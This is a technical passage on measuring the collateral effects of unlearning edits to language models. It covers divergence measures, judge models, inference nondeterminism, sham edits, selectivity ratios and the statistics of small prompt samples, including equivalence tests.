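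How often answers flip also depends on the questions. In Khan and Tiwari's experiment, the same 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of choices on questions like those in the model's training data and 21.4% on the benchmark questions. The model was much less confident on the benchmark, where its top option was less than 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up on 59% of questions, compared with 4% of the familiar ones. So if the baseline is less confident about space missions than about general knowledge, an edit that disturbs both rings of prompts equally will flip more answers about space missions. Reporting the baseline's typical margin between its top two options in each ring lets readers judge how much of the difference in flips the baseline's confidence might explain.

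Counting flips also misses any shift in probability too small to change the model's choice. Multiple-choice scoring often compares only the probabilities of the letters A to D, so it can also miss that the model now prefers some other token. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, examined these scores for a question about viruses after unlearning hazardous biology. After NPO, all four letters had similarly low probabilities, well below those of the tokens the model now preferred. Multiple-choice scoring recorded only a wrong answer, D, but when the model was asked to write its answer, it repeated "@nate" over and over. The RMU-edited model also chose D and wrote an ungrammatical sentence. This was one on-target question, where the developer wants a wrong answer, but the scoring method could miss the same kind of failure on off-target questions.

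### The perplexity ratio

The perplexity ratio uses every token of a text instead of one decision per question. If *p* is the probability that the baseline gives to the token that actually comes next, and *q* is the unlearned model's probability for the same token, then

ln(perplexity ratio) = average of (ln *p* − ln *q*) over all tokens.

The ratio needs no questions or answer keys, so a tester can compute it on any text, as Su and colleagues did with Wikipedia passages. A ratio clearly above 1 suggests damage. But the ratio can stay at 1 even when many probabilities change, because rises and falls cancel here too. If the edit doubles the probability of half the tokens and halves that of the others, the ratio is exactly 1. Dutta and colleagues found that quantization changed the log-probabilities of individual tokens much as symmetric random noise would. Such noise leaves perplexity unchanged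 at any strength, while the text the model writes gets worse.

The ratio also ignores every token except the one in the text. An edit could reshuffle all the alternatives without affecting it.

### Distances between next-token probabilities

KL divergence and total variation avoid both problems because they compare the full sets of probabilities at each position and are never negative. But the two models must be at the same point in the same text. If they write freely, their texts soon differ, and any later difference in probabilities partly reflects the different words before it. Teacher forcing solves this. The tester feeds both models a fixed text, such as the baseline's own answer to the prompt, and records the probabilities each model gives for the next token at every position, regardless of what it would have written.

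Let *p*(*v*) be the baseline's probability for token *v* at one position, and *q*(*v*) the unlearned model's. Then

KL = Σ *p*(*v*) ln[*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)]

TV = ½ Σ |*p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)|

where both sums run over all tokens in the vocabulary and TV stands for total variation. KL with natural logarithms is in units called nats. It can grow without limit, while total variation stays between 0 and 1. The tester averages either one over the positions in the text. Total variation also has a plain meaning: no token, and no group of tokens, has changed in probability by more than this amount.

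Suppose a recipe reads "Add a cup of", and the baseline considers only three continuations. Two different edits change its probabilities as follows.

| Model | flour | sugar | milk | KL (nats) | Total variation | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | – | flour |
| Edit A | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.032 | 0.12 | sugar |
| Edit B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.10 | flour |

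For edit A, total variation is ½(0.10 + 0.12 + 0.02) = 0.12, and KL is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.42) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.18) = 0.032. The two edits are about equally far from the baseline on both measures, but only edit A changes what the model would write. Edit B makes the model's original choice more probable. If the text continues with "milk", edit B leaves the perplexity ratio at exactly 1.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) proves that the most likely token can change only if total variation at that position is at least half the baseline's margin. In the recipe example, the margin is 0.20, so an edit with a total variation below 0.10 could not have replaced "flour" as the top token. If the baseline gave "flour" 0.95 and "sugar" 0.03, total variation would have to reach at least 0.46. Margins this large are common on generic prompts,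 where total variation still measures shifts too small to change the top token.

KL responds much more strongly than total variation when an edit almost eliminates a token. If the edit cuts a token's probability from 0.01 to one in ten billion and spreads the removed probability over the other tokens, total variation is only 0.01, but KL is about 0.17 nats, more than five times its value for either recipe edit. Unlearning methods that lower the probability of forget-set text might well nearly eliminate the same words in other contexts, so KL is worth recording even if the main result is in total variation.

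Averages can also hide a change confined to one word. If an answer has 50 tokens and the edit changes only the token that carries the fact, the average total variation cannot exceed 0.02. The tester should therefore report the largest values along with the average, or score only the tokens of a short answer.

Storing probabilities for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more at every position takes a lot of space, so researchers usually keep only those of the most likely tokens. Felicio kept the baseline's top 64 and lumped the rest together, which lowered total variation by a median of 0.1%. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares a model before and after an edit, uses the most likely tokens from both models. That seems better suited to unlearning, since a damaged model may give high probability to tokens that have almost none in the baseline.

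### How many words a given distance changes

Average total variation is usually close to the share of positions where the most likely token changes. Felicio compared the two using teacher forcing on 802 altered copies of 19 open models. Some copies had compressed weights, and others had lost whole layers or had random noise added to their weights. The median ratio of the share of changed tokens to total variation was 1.05, and for 95% of the copies it lay between 0.89 and 1.29. At the median ratio, an average total variation of 0.03 means that about 3% of the most likely tokens have changed.

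KL was harder to convert into a share of changed top tokens. If a change to the model shifts its internal scores for the tokens slightly, total variation grows in proportion to the shift and KL in proportion to its square. The share of top tokens that change should therefore be proportional to the square root of KL, and for any one model and set of texts it roughly was. But the constant of proportionality varied about fourfold across models and texts, from 0.13 to 0.57, so an average KL of 0.01 nats could mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of top tokens changed.

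Most of this variation comes from averaging KL over tokens before taking the square root. For example, two texts of equal length can both have an average KL of 0.01 nats, one because every token has a KL of 0.01 and the other because one token in 25 has a KL of 0.25 and the rest have none. If each token's chance of changing is proportional to the square root of its own KL, the even text will have five times as many changes as the uneven one. In Felicio's data, school maths problems resembled the uneven text because most of their tokens are nearly certain, while ordinary Wikipedia prose was closer to the even one.

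Testing whether an edit changed a model less off target than on target means comparing different texts, which may make the measures less reliable. Felicio took pairs of altered models whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. When the two came from different models and texts, the one with more changes had the lower KL in 10.8% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3%. When the model and texts were the same, it had the lower KL in only 0.2% of pairs.

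Felicio's paper is a single-author preprint about compression, and it did not test unlearning. Its checks on new material included Python code, where the ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for eight of the models, within the much wider range Felicio had predicted. For a model from outside the original study, the median on code was 0.91.

Applying the result to unlearning is an inference, and it may not hold. Felicio's explanation of the ratio assumes that an alteration moves the scores roughly like random noise, towards a change of decision about as often as away from one. But unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning that pushes particular tokens in a chosen direction. Felicio says users must check the ratio for fine-tuned models instead of assuming it.

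Khan and Tiwari found that the conversion can fail badly. For rounded weights, the median ratio in their small model was 0.92 on familiar questions, close to Felicio's figure. When they deleted layers, it was 0.07. Deletion made the model far less confident (with seven layers gone, average confidence fell from 92% to 35%) but seldom changed which option it ranked first. An unlearning edit that merely flattened the model's probabilities would also produce a large total variation and few changed words. The tester can measure both total variation and changed words in the same run, so the conversion is unnecessary. Calculating the final probabilities at 32-bit precision is a precaution against spurious changes, which can occur when the top two tokens are exactly tied. At 16 bits, Felicio found such ties at a median of 1.16% of positions.

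### Distance is not damage

None of these distances show whether the unlearned model has become worse. In one of Felicio's comparisons, two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B gave nearly the same divergence and the same rate of changed tokens on maths problems, but accuracy on those problems fell 33.3 points with one and rose 4.8 points with the other.

Nikolić and colleagues examined 28 compressed versions of one model and 41 of another. Across all versions, higher KL went with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and the perplexity ratio and the share of matching top tokens did no better. KL's correlation with scores is weak in this group partly by construction, because the researchers set the cutoff for "closest" at a point where the correlation was no longer statistically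 significant. Within the group, KL still tracked the number of answers that flipped between right and wrong, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.55, but it was a poor guide to whether scores rose or fell.

Some researchers examine the weights. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes 12 edited models, 11 of which scored within about a point of the original on every set of questions. For six of those 11, a measure based on the weights indicated mainly collateral change. The data were insufficient to determine whether the questions had missed a real effect or the weights had changed without consequences. Because a selectivity claim is about outputs, such a result is a reason to try more prompts but is not in itself evidence against the claim.

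### Judging free text

Users mostly read whole answers, and even rare token changes alter most long answers. If the top token changes at 1% of positions, and the changes are independent, a 200-token answer has only a 13% chance of staying the same word for word. Felicio found that changes cluster, so the real chance is somewhat higher. Many of the altered answers will still mean the same thing. "Caesar was killed in 44 BC" and "The assassination took place in 44 BC" start differently but give the same date. Teacher forcing, by contrast, can understate the difference. The unlearned model predicts each token from the fixed text instead of its own earlier output, so an edit that makes it ramble after one bad word may look mild.

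Exact matching is therefore too strict for long answers. Many researchers use word overlap instead, often ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), for example, uses it to measure collateral damage, comparing the unlearned model's answers with the original model's. But overlap is a poor guide to meaning. *LexFlip* (2026) makes small edits that change the legal force of sentences from Quebec statutes, such as replacing "must" with "may". On average, the edited sentences still shared 93% of their distinct tokens with the originals. Conversely, in a case reported by *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 to 0.20 after unlearning, but the answer still revealed the language an author wrote in, which the edit should have removed.

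People can compare the meanings of answers but can't read thousands of them, so researchers often have another language model judge them. This can reveal damage that benchmarks miss. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) tested a model from which RMU had removed hazardous biology knowledge. The researchers wrote 105 harmless questions around keywords from the forget set and had a judge grade the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade fell from 7.8 before the edit to 4.5 after it. Nearly half of the edited model's answers got the lowest grade, which none of the original model's answers had received. Accuracy on the MMLU benchmark fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

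The free-text format explains only part of that contrast. The same model's score fell only from 7.26 to 6.96 on MT-Bench, a set of generic conversations that a judge also grades. Ko and colleagues' questions were closer to the target, which probably mattered more than their format.

Judges also make errors. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench. One compressed version of Llama-2-13B scored 6.86, compared with 6.52 for the original, and they attributed such gains to noise in the grading. Their clearest evidence of harm was in Llama-2-70B, where 4-bit compression lowered the score from 7.43 to 7.02. That drop is only slightly larger than the gain they attributed to noise, but it is more convincing because all six compressed versions of that model scored lower than the original, and because they read the answers themselves and found more mistakes.

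Different judges can also give different scores but rank the models in the same order. Fan and colleagues used three judges to count how many of a model's answers implied the correct one: two models trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and GPT-4o mini. For the model before unlearning, the figures were 70%, 72% and 62%. All three judges scored ELM well above RMU, and RMU above NPO. The tester should therefore use the same judge for both models and repeat at least part of the grading with another.

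The judge should also not be told which model wrote which answer. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) labels the answers only "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2", and its instructions to the judge do not mention unlearning. A win rate of 0.5 means the two models did equally well overall, but their answers may still differ, because wins and losses cancel. *Learning What to Forget* reasonably does not penalise a rate above 0.5, but when the claim is about change, such a rate also counts as a difference.

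It helps to ask the judge separately which answer in each pair is better and whether the two answers say the same thing. Counting the pairs judged different gives a flip count for free text. The judge will sometimes report differences that don't exist, so the tester should check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

For some tasks, a program can replace the judge. Fan and colleagues used maths word problems, where only the final number counts, and instructions that a program can verify, such as a required length. NPO did substantially worse than RMU on these tasks. They describe the two methods' multiple-choice results as comparable, but NPO scored 46% on MMLU and RMU 60%. A broad benchmark would therefore have given some warning here too.

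### Which measures to use for which claim

Two or three of these measures are enough for each of the four claims people make about selectivity, if the tester picks them before seeing the results.

| Claim about off-target prompts | Measures |
|---|---|
| The outputs are identical | Exact comparison of written answers; the largest total variation at any token |
| The outputs differ by less than a margin | Share of short answers that change, including from wrong to wrong; average and largest total variation; share of long answers whose meaning changes |
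| Quality has not fallen | Accuracy, with gains and losses listed separately; free-text tasks that a program can check; blind comparison by a judge |
| Outputs change less off target than on target | Average total variation and share of changed answers, computed in the same way for both groups |

For the claim about a margin, the share of changed answers is easiest for outsiders to understand, while total variation is more sensitive on prompts where the baseline is confident. A classifier trained to tell the two models' answers apart can detect differences that both measures miss. With any of these methods, the tester should run both models on the same hardware and select the most likely token at every step, because random sampling or a change of machine can alter answers even without an edit.

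## Comparison runs: noise, sham edits and on-target checks

Suppose the baseline and the edited model answer 200 off-target questions and 12 of the answers differ. Removing the target may have caused the differences, but so might random variation between runs, or any further training of the same length. To distinguish these causes, the tester needs a second run of the baseline and a sham edit, which is an edit of the same kind and size that doesn't aim at the target. The tester also needs results for on-target prompts, to see how much the edit changes those answers on the same measure.

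### How much the baseline differs from itself

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token (this is called greedy decoding), so in theory its answers never vary.

An unedited model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes 1,000 runs of Qwen3-235B at that setting with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", which produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random had at most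 about an 8% chance of matching word for word. A tester who compared one answer from the original model with one from an edited model would probably have found a difference on this prompt even if the edit had changed nothing.

Rounding can make the same model respond differently to the same prompt. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many prompts together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. Other people's requests can therefore slightly change the token probabilities for a given prompt. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and every later token then depends on the changed text.

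Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. At the usual 16-bit precision, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on 500 maths problems had a standard deviation of 0.94 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or about five problems. At 32 bits, the standard deviation was 0.13 points.

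The noise also depends on how sure the model is. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran the same prompts, batched with different questions, and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied by similar amounts, and those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. The tester should therefore measure the noise floor separately for each ring of off-target prompts and for the on-target prompts.

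A tester can easily measure a noise floor that is too low. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the arithmetic is repeatable when the server processes exactly the same requests together. If the tester sends the baseline the same prompts in the same order twice, the answers may be identical and the noise floor will appear to be zero. But the unlearned model's answers differ in length from the baseline's and leave the batch at different times, so its run contains batching noise that the baseline's repeat did not. Shuffling the prompts before every run of either model makes the repeat a fairer comparison.

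### Matching the settings

Small changes are hard to detect when the noise floor is high, so it is worth lowering the floor before measuring them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) shows how much matched settings help with this. DiFR is a method for checking whether a company that serves an open model really runs the version it advertises. Like a selectivity test, it has to distinguish a real change in the model from harmless noise.

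At temperatures above 0, the software commonly picks a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. A seed determines the random numbers, so two runs with the same seed can pick different tokens only if the scores have changed. Karvonen and colleagues generated text under various conditions, fed it through a reference copy of the model with the original seed, and counted how often the reference would have picked the same token. The table gives the percentage of matching tokens for two models.

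| Change from the reference set-up | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Different type of GPU | 99 | 97 |
| Different software for running the model | 99 | 95 |
| Stored results for earlier tokens cut to 8 bits | 97 | 96 |
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 92 | 93 |
| Different seed | 76 | 85 |

For Llama, changing only the seed changed 24% of the tokens, while cutting the weights to 4 bits with the seed fixed changed 8%, well above the fixed-seed noise floor of 1%. Qwen was more sensitive to the set-up, and switching the software changed slightly more of its tokens than one of the two kinds of compression did. On matched hardware, Karvonen and colleagues needed only a few thousand tokens to reliably detect a rise in Qwen's temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. They could not reliably detect it when they pooled runs from different GPUs as their reference.

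Matching seeds token by token works only with teacher forcing. Once two freely written answers diverge, the same random numbers apply to different texts.

Both models must also receive the prompt in the same form. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services offering Llama-3.1-8B, and three diverged more from the reference than the other two. Two of those three used an older template for formatting the user's message, with an older system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Karvonen and colleagues think this probably explains much of the difference. An edited model saved with a different template could fail a selectivity test for the same reason.

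Special software can remove the batching noise. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines that do the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affects the order of additions, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for a widely used server program. This version accepts a seed with each request and runs about 34% slower on average. The routines still depend on the GPU's design, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out, so both models need to run on the same type of GPU. When such software isn't used, Yuan and colleagues recommend either a single greedy run at 32-bit precision or several sampled runs with error bars.

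With a noise floor of zero, any remaining difference comes from the edit, but it may still be trivial. A tiny change in the weights can swap two nearly tied tokens, just as rounding can, and "New York City" is no worse an answer than "Queens, New York". The ordinary noise floor is still a useful scale because users see that much variation anyway. For another scale, Karvonen and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of a small deliberate change that the tester is willing to tolerate, such as the 8-bit storage in the table. The result could help set the equivalence margin.

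### Several answers per prompt

If a claim concerns the answers users will get, the tester should sample several answers per prompt from each model at the temperature used in deployment. D(B, U) is the share of answer pairs that disagree when one answer comes from the baseline and the other from the unlearned model. D(B, B), the noise floor, is the same share when both answers are sampled separately from the baseline, and D(U, U) is the share when both come from the unlearned model.

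Subtracting the noise floor alone can hide a change if the edit makes the model more certain. Suppose a prompt asks for the name of a fruit. The baseline answers "apple" 60% of the time and "banana" 40%, while the unlearned model answers "apple" 90% of the time and "banana" 10%. Two baseline answers disagree 48% of the time, but a baseline answer and an unlearned one disagree only 42% of the time. The difference between the models is below the noise floor, although the edit has clearly changed the answers. Subtracting the average of the two models' disagreement with themselves solves the problem:

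net change = D(B, U) − ½[D(B, B) + D(U, U)]

Here D(U, U) is 18%, so the net change is 42% − 33% = 9%. When two answers are scored only as matching or not matching, the net change equals half the sum of the squared differences between the two models' probabilities for each answer. It is zero only if both models give each answer the same probability, but an estimate from a few samples will vary around the true value and can be negative.

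Ten answers from each model give 45 pairs of baseline answers and 100 pairs that match a baseline answer with one from the edited model. All of these pairs come from a single prompt, and sampling more answers cannot make up for having too few prompts.

### Sham edits

Even a difference well above the noise floor may have little to do with the target. Unlearning is a form of fine-tuning, and further training on almost anything shifts a model's answers. To measure that shift, the tester makes a sham edit from the same baseline, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps as the real edit but a different target.

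One version trains on the retain set alone, without the part of the loss that pushes the target out, to show what the retain set does by itself. In the Challenger experiment, for example, a retain-only run would probably improve accuracy on reworded retained questions about as much as the NPO edit did. That would confirm that the NPO edit's gain came from the retain set, not from forgetting the disaster.

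In another version, the developer unlearns an unrelated subject. For comparison with the Challenger edit, this could be 25 facts about a football final, written as questions of the same form. The off-target prompts must then be distant from both subjects. If both edits damage general knowledge equally, the method itself is probably too destructive, and gentler settings may help. If only the Challenger edit damages some piece of knowledge, that knowledge is probably entangled with the target, and the developer can try adding it to the retain set.

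A sham edit helps explain the damage a real edit does, but that damage still counts. If the real edit and the sham both change 5% of the answers to generic prompts, the developer's claim that the real edit changes fewer than 2% is false.

Two edits run for the same number of steps can differ in size, because one subject can be easier to unlearn than another. The tester should therefore also compare how far each edit moved the weights and how much of the subject it targeted was removed. Several sham edits are better than one, since their side effects vary with the subject.

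Few sham edits have been published. *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark on knowledge shared by forget and retain texts, and *FIT to Forget* (2026), a study of repeated unlearning, both train a comparison model on the retain set alone. But they start from a model that has not learned the forget set, so the result approximates retraining without that set. A retain-only sham edit would start from the baseline, which has already learned the target.

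The closest thing to a collection of sham edits comes from Su and colleagues, who unlearned 100 forget sets on ten topics with identical settings. They tested the edited models on every topic, so an edit aimed at one topic can serve as a sham for the other nine. The edits damaged their own topics more than the others, so at least part of the damage depends on what the edit targets. Su and colleagues ran these edits on a single GPU, so limited compute is a poor reason to leave out the sham for models of about eight billion parameters.

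### On-target checks

The on-target prompts go through the same procedure as the off-target prompts, with the same settings, measure and number of answers per prompt. If the edit barely changed the on-target answers, a small off-target change is not evidence that the edit is selective.

This run also checks the test itself. If someone loads the baseline's weights twice by mistake, the test will show no off-target changes, as it would for a perfectly selective edit, but it will show no on-target changes either. The same happens if the measure is too coarse to register the kind of change the edit makes.

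### Selectivity as a contrast

The tester can then divide the off-target change by the on-target change, after subtracting the noise from each:

selectivity ratio = (off-target change − off-target noise) / (on-target change − on-target noise)

Suppose 6% of off-target answers changed, with a noise floor of 4%, and 72% of on-target answers changed, with a noise floor of 5%. Subtracting the noise floors leaves 2 and 67 percentage points, so the ratio of off-target to on-target change is 2/67, or 0.03. Without the subtraction, it would be 0.08. A low ratio means the edit was selective, and a ratio of 1 means it changed both groups equally.

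The collateral damage ratio of Su and colleagues applies the same idea to perplexity:

ρ = ln(off-target perplexity ratio) / ln(on-target perplexity ratio)

Each logarithm is the rise in the model's average loss per token. A value near 0 means little collateral damage, and a value above 1 means the loss rose more on the off-target text than on the target text. Noise matters little in the experiment, because computing perplexity on a fixed text involves no random sampling and the changes were large.

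For Llama under gradient ascent, Su and colleagues list average perplexity ratios of 4.97 on the forget sets, 3.49 on the same topic and 2.31 on other topics, next to their accuracy results. (These are slightly lower than the averages they give elsewhere for the same set-up.) The collateral damage ratio is then ln 3.49 / ln 4.97 = 0.78 for the same topic and ln 2.31 / ln 4.97 = 0.52 for other topics. Other ways of measuring damage give different ratios for the same edits:

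| Measure of damage | Forget sets | Same topic | Other topics | Ratio, same topic | Ratio, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss per token | 1.60 | 1.25 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Perplexity ratio minus 1 | 3.97 | 2.49 | 1.31 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy lost (percentage points) | 9.3 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

If the tester had required a ratio below 0.5 on other topics, the edits would have failed on loss and passed on accuracy. The first two rows use the same perplexities and differ only in the logarithm. Accuracy may look better because it misses shifts too small to change an answer. Because the verdict depends on the measure, the tester has to choose the measure before seeing the results.

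Because every topic was the target in turn, the figure of 0.52 also roughly estimates the effect of a sham edit. On average, an edit aimed at another topic harmed the model's performance on a passage about half as much as an edit aimed at the passage itself. So with gradient ascent, roughly half of the apparent forgetting would have happened whatever the target was.

The values of 0.78 and 0.52 are ratios of averages, which can differ a lot from the average ratio. Suppose one edit raises the loss by 2.0 on target and 0.2 off target, and another raises it by 0.2 on both. Their off-target to on-target ratios are 0.1 and 1.0, which average 0.55. Averaging the increases first gives 0.2/1.1, or 0.18, because the stronger edit accounts for most of the on-target average. Su and colleagues define their ratio for each pair of forget set and evaluation set. A tester with several edits should likewise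 calculate the ratio for each edit and report the spread.

The ratio is unreliable for weak edits. In the weakest case Su and colleagues report, NPO or UNDIAL multiplied perplexity on the forget sets by only 1.05. A 1% rise in off-target perplexity would then give a ratio of 0.20, and a 3% rise would give 0.61, so a small error in either measurement could change the verdict.

The ratio can look good for a very destructive edit even when the off-target damage is serious. If an edit multiplied perplexity on the target by 12.85, as gradient ascent did with Qwen, and also doubled perplexity on bread recipes, the ratio would be only 0.27. If further training raised perplexity on the target a thousandfold while perplexity on the recipes stayed doubled, the ratio would fall to 0.10.

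*DUSK* handles this by keeping the off-target change roughly equal across methods. It stops each method after the first epoch (one pass through the training data) in which the score on knowledge found only in the retain set drops below 70, then compares how much the methods have forgotten. *Learning What to Forget* uses a single score that credits forgetting only to the extent that it did not harm performance on the retain set. Both are useful for ranking methods. For a claim about one edited model, the tester should report the net off-target and on-target changes alongside their ratio, and the off-target change must be below the equivalence margin however large the on-target change is.

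## What a small sample of prompts can show

In a hypothetical test of 20 on-target and 20 off-target questions, the edit changes 18 answers in the first group and 1 in the second. This is very strong evidence that the edit changes more answers on target than off. If it affected both groups equally, at least 18 of the 19 changed answers would fall in the on-target group by chance only about three times in 100 million.

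The same result is poor evidence that the edit changes *only* on-target answers. One off-target answer did change, so the most the tester could claim is that such changes are rare. The observed rate is 5%, but the true rate, over all the off-target questions the tester might have drawn, could be much higher. If that rate is *p*, the chance that at most one of 20 answers changes is

(1 − *p*)^20 + 20*p*(1 − *p*)^19.

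The probability of seeing so few off-target changes falls to 5% when the true off-target rate, *p*, is about 0.22. The one-sided 95% upper limit on that rate is therefore about 22%. Limits calculated this way fall below the true rate in at most one test in 20. The result is compatible with an edit that changes a fifth of all off-target answers. The corresponding lower limit for the on-target group is 72%, so even at these limits the two rates differ by about 50 percentage points.

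### When no answer changes

If none of *n* off-target answers changes, the limit is easier to derive. The chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The table lists this limit, the limit when one answer changes, and the chance that a test will show no change when the edit affects 5% or 1% of prompts.

| Off-target prompts | Limit if none changed | Limit if one changed | Chance of seeing no change, true rate 5% | Chance of seeing no change, true rate 1% |
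|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | almost 0 | 5% |

Finding no changed answers on 20 off-target prompts rules out only quite widespread changes. An edit that alters one off-target answer in 20 will pass this test more than a third of the time, and one that alters one in 100 will usually pass.

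The limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which makes 0.05^(1/*n*) close to 1 − 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983 for doctors who had not yet seen a particular complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, which by the same rule correspond to series of about 750 and 25 operations.

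Another of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples is closer to a selectivity test because it involves a known background rate. A dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye has caused none in 167 patients. The upper limit for the new dye is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one, so these results do not show that the new dye is as safe as the old one. Showing that would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction. A tester faces the same problem when trying to show that an edit changes no more answers than the noise floor. If the noise floor is low, a few dozen prompts are too few to show this, even if none of the answers change.

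Replacing 0.05 in the formula with another error rate gives the limit at a different confidence level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (2004) recommends this option for small early trials. At 99% confidence, 20 unchanged answers give a limit of 21%.

Bayesian methods can give much smaller upper limits by combining the data with a prior, which states how plausible each rate seemed before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, showed that the limit depends heavily on the prior. With 20 trials and no events, priors that are all meant to express ignorance give 95% limits anywhere from nearly zero to 13.3%. For the new dye, they tried a prior centred on the old dye's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk was less than five times as high. This reduced the limit after 167 patients from 1.8% to 0.11%.

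Winkler and colleagues argue that people should use what they know instead of feigning ignorance. A tester who has measured dozens of similar edits could reasonably use those results to choose a prior. But a tester whose prior favors few off-target changes is assuming much of what a selectivity test is supposed to establish, so readers also need the limit calculated from the data alone.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

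Testers often compare accuracy instead of counting changes, and report that the difference was "not statistically significant". With 20 questions, even a severe loss of accuracy can fail to reach significance. Suppose the edit turns five right answers wrong and no wrong answers right, so that accuracy falls by 25 percentage points. If the edit had no overall effect on accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and all five would go the same way with probability 2 × (½)^5, or 6.25%. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the drop is not significant. Six losses and no gains, a fall of 30 points, would be.

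Medical researchers have long made this mistake. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The trial needed an estimated 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, so it had only a 5% chance of reaching significance even if one treatment was better by the amount that mattered to doctors. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

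Repeating small tests doesn't help if the tester reads each one separately. Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five found a significant benefit, but all 24 together showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. In the same way, three selectivity tests of 20 prompts that each find "no significant change" may together provide good evidence of a change. *A review of high impact journals* (Hemming, Javid and Taljaard, 2022) found that such misreadings of non-significant results were common in reports of randomised trials.

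With a very large sample of prompts, even a drop of a tenth of a percentage point becomes statistically significant, though few users would notice it. Significance depends on both the size of the change and the size of the sample, so it can't be used alone to tell whether a change is negligible.

### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test directly checks whether the change is smaller than the equivalence margin. Suppose the tester decides beforehand that a change in accuracy of less than two percentage points is negligible. The usual procedure, which the psychologist Daniël Lakens has done much to popularise, is to run two one-sided tests. The first tests the hypothesis that accuracy fell by two points or more, and the second tests the hypothesis that it rose by two points or more. If the tester can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they may conclude that the change lies within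 the margin.

The same result can be read from a confidence interval. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% interval for the change lies entirely between −2 and +2. (The figure is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.) The interval can fall in several places:

| 90% interval for the change in accuracy, in points | Conclusion with a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|
| −0.8 to +0.6 | Any change is negligible |
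| −1.6 to −0.4 | Accuracy probably fell, but by a negligible amount |
| −4.5 to +1.5 | The sample is too small to decide |
| −5.0 to −2.4 | Accuracy fell by more than the margin |

In an ordinary significance test, the first and third rows would both show "no significant difference". The distinction between them matters to the developer because, of the two, only the third is compatible with a loss of more than four points.

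Some claims need only one of the two tests. To show that quality has not fallen by more than the margin, the tester can ignore the upper limit. A claim about the share of answers that changed needs only the upper limit, because the share cannot be negative. In the opening example, the result would have met a margin of 25% but not one of 10%.

*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, recommends equivalence tests and intervals for assessing whether a *meaningful* effect is absent, and likelihood ratios and Bayes factors for assessing whether *any* effect is absent. Selectivity tests should look for the absence of a meaningful effect, since almost any edit has some effect on the model's probabilities.

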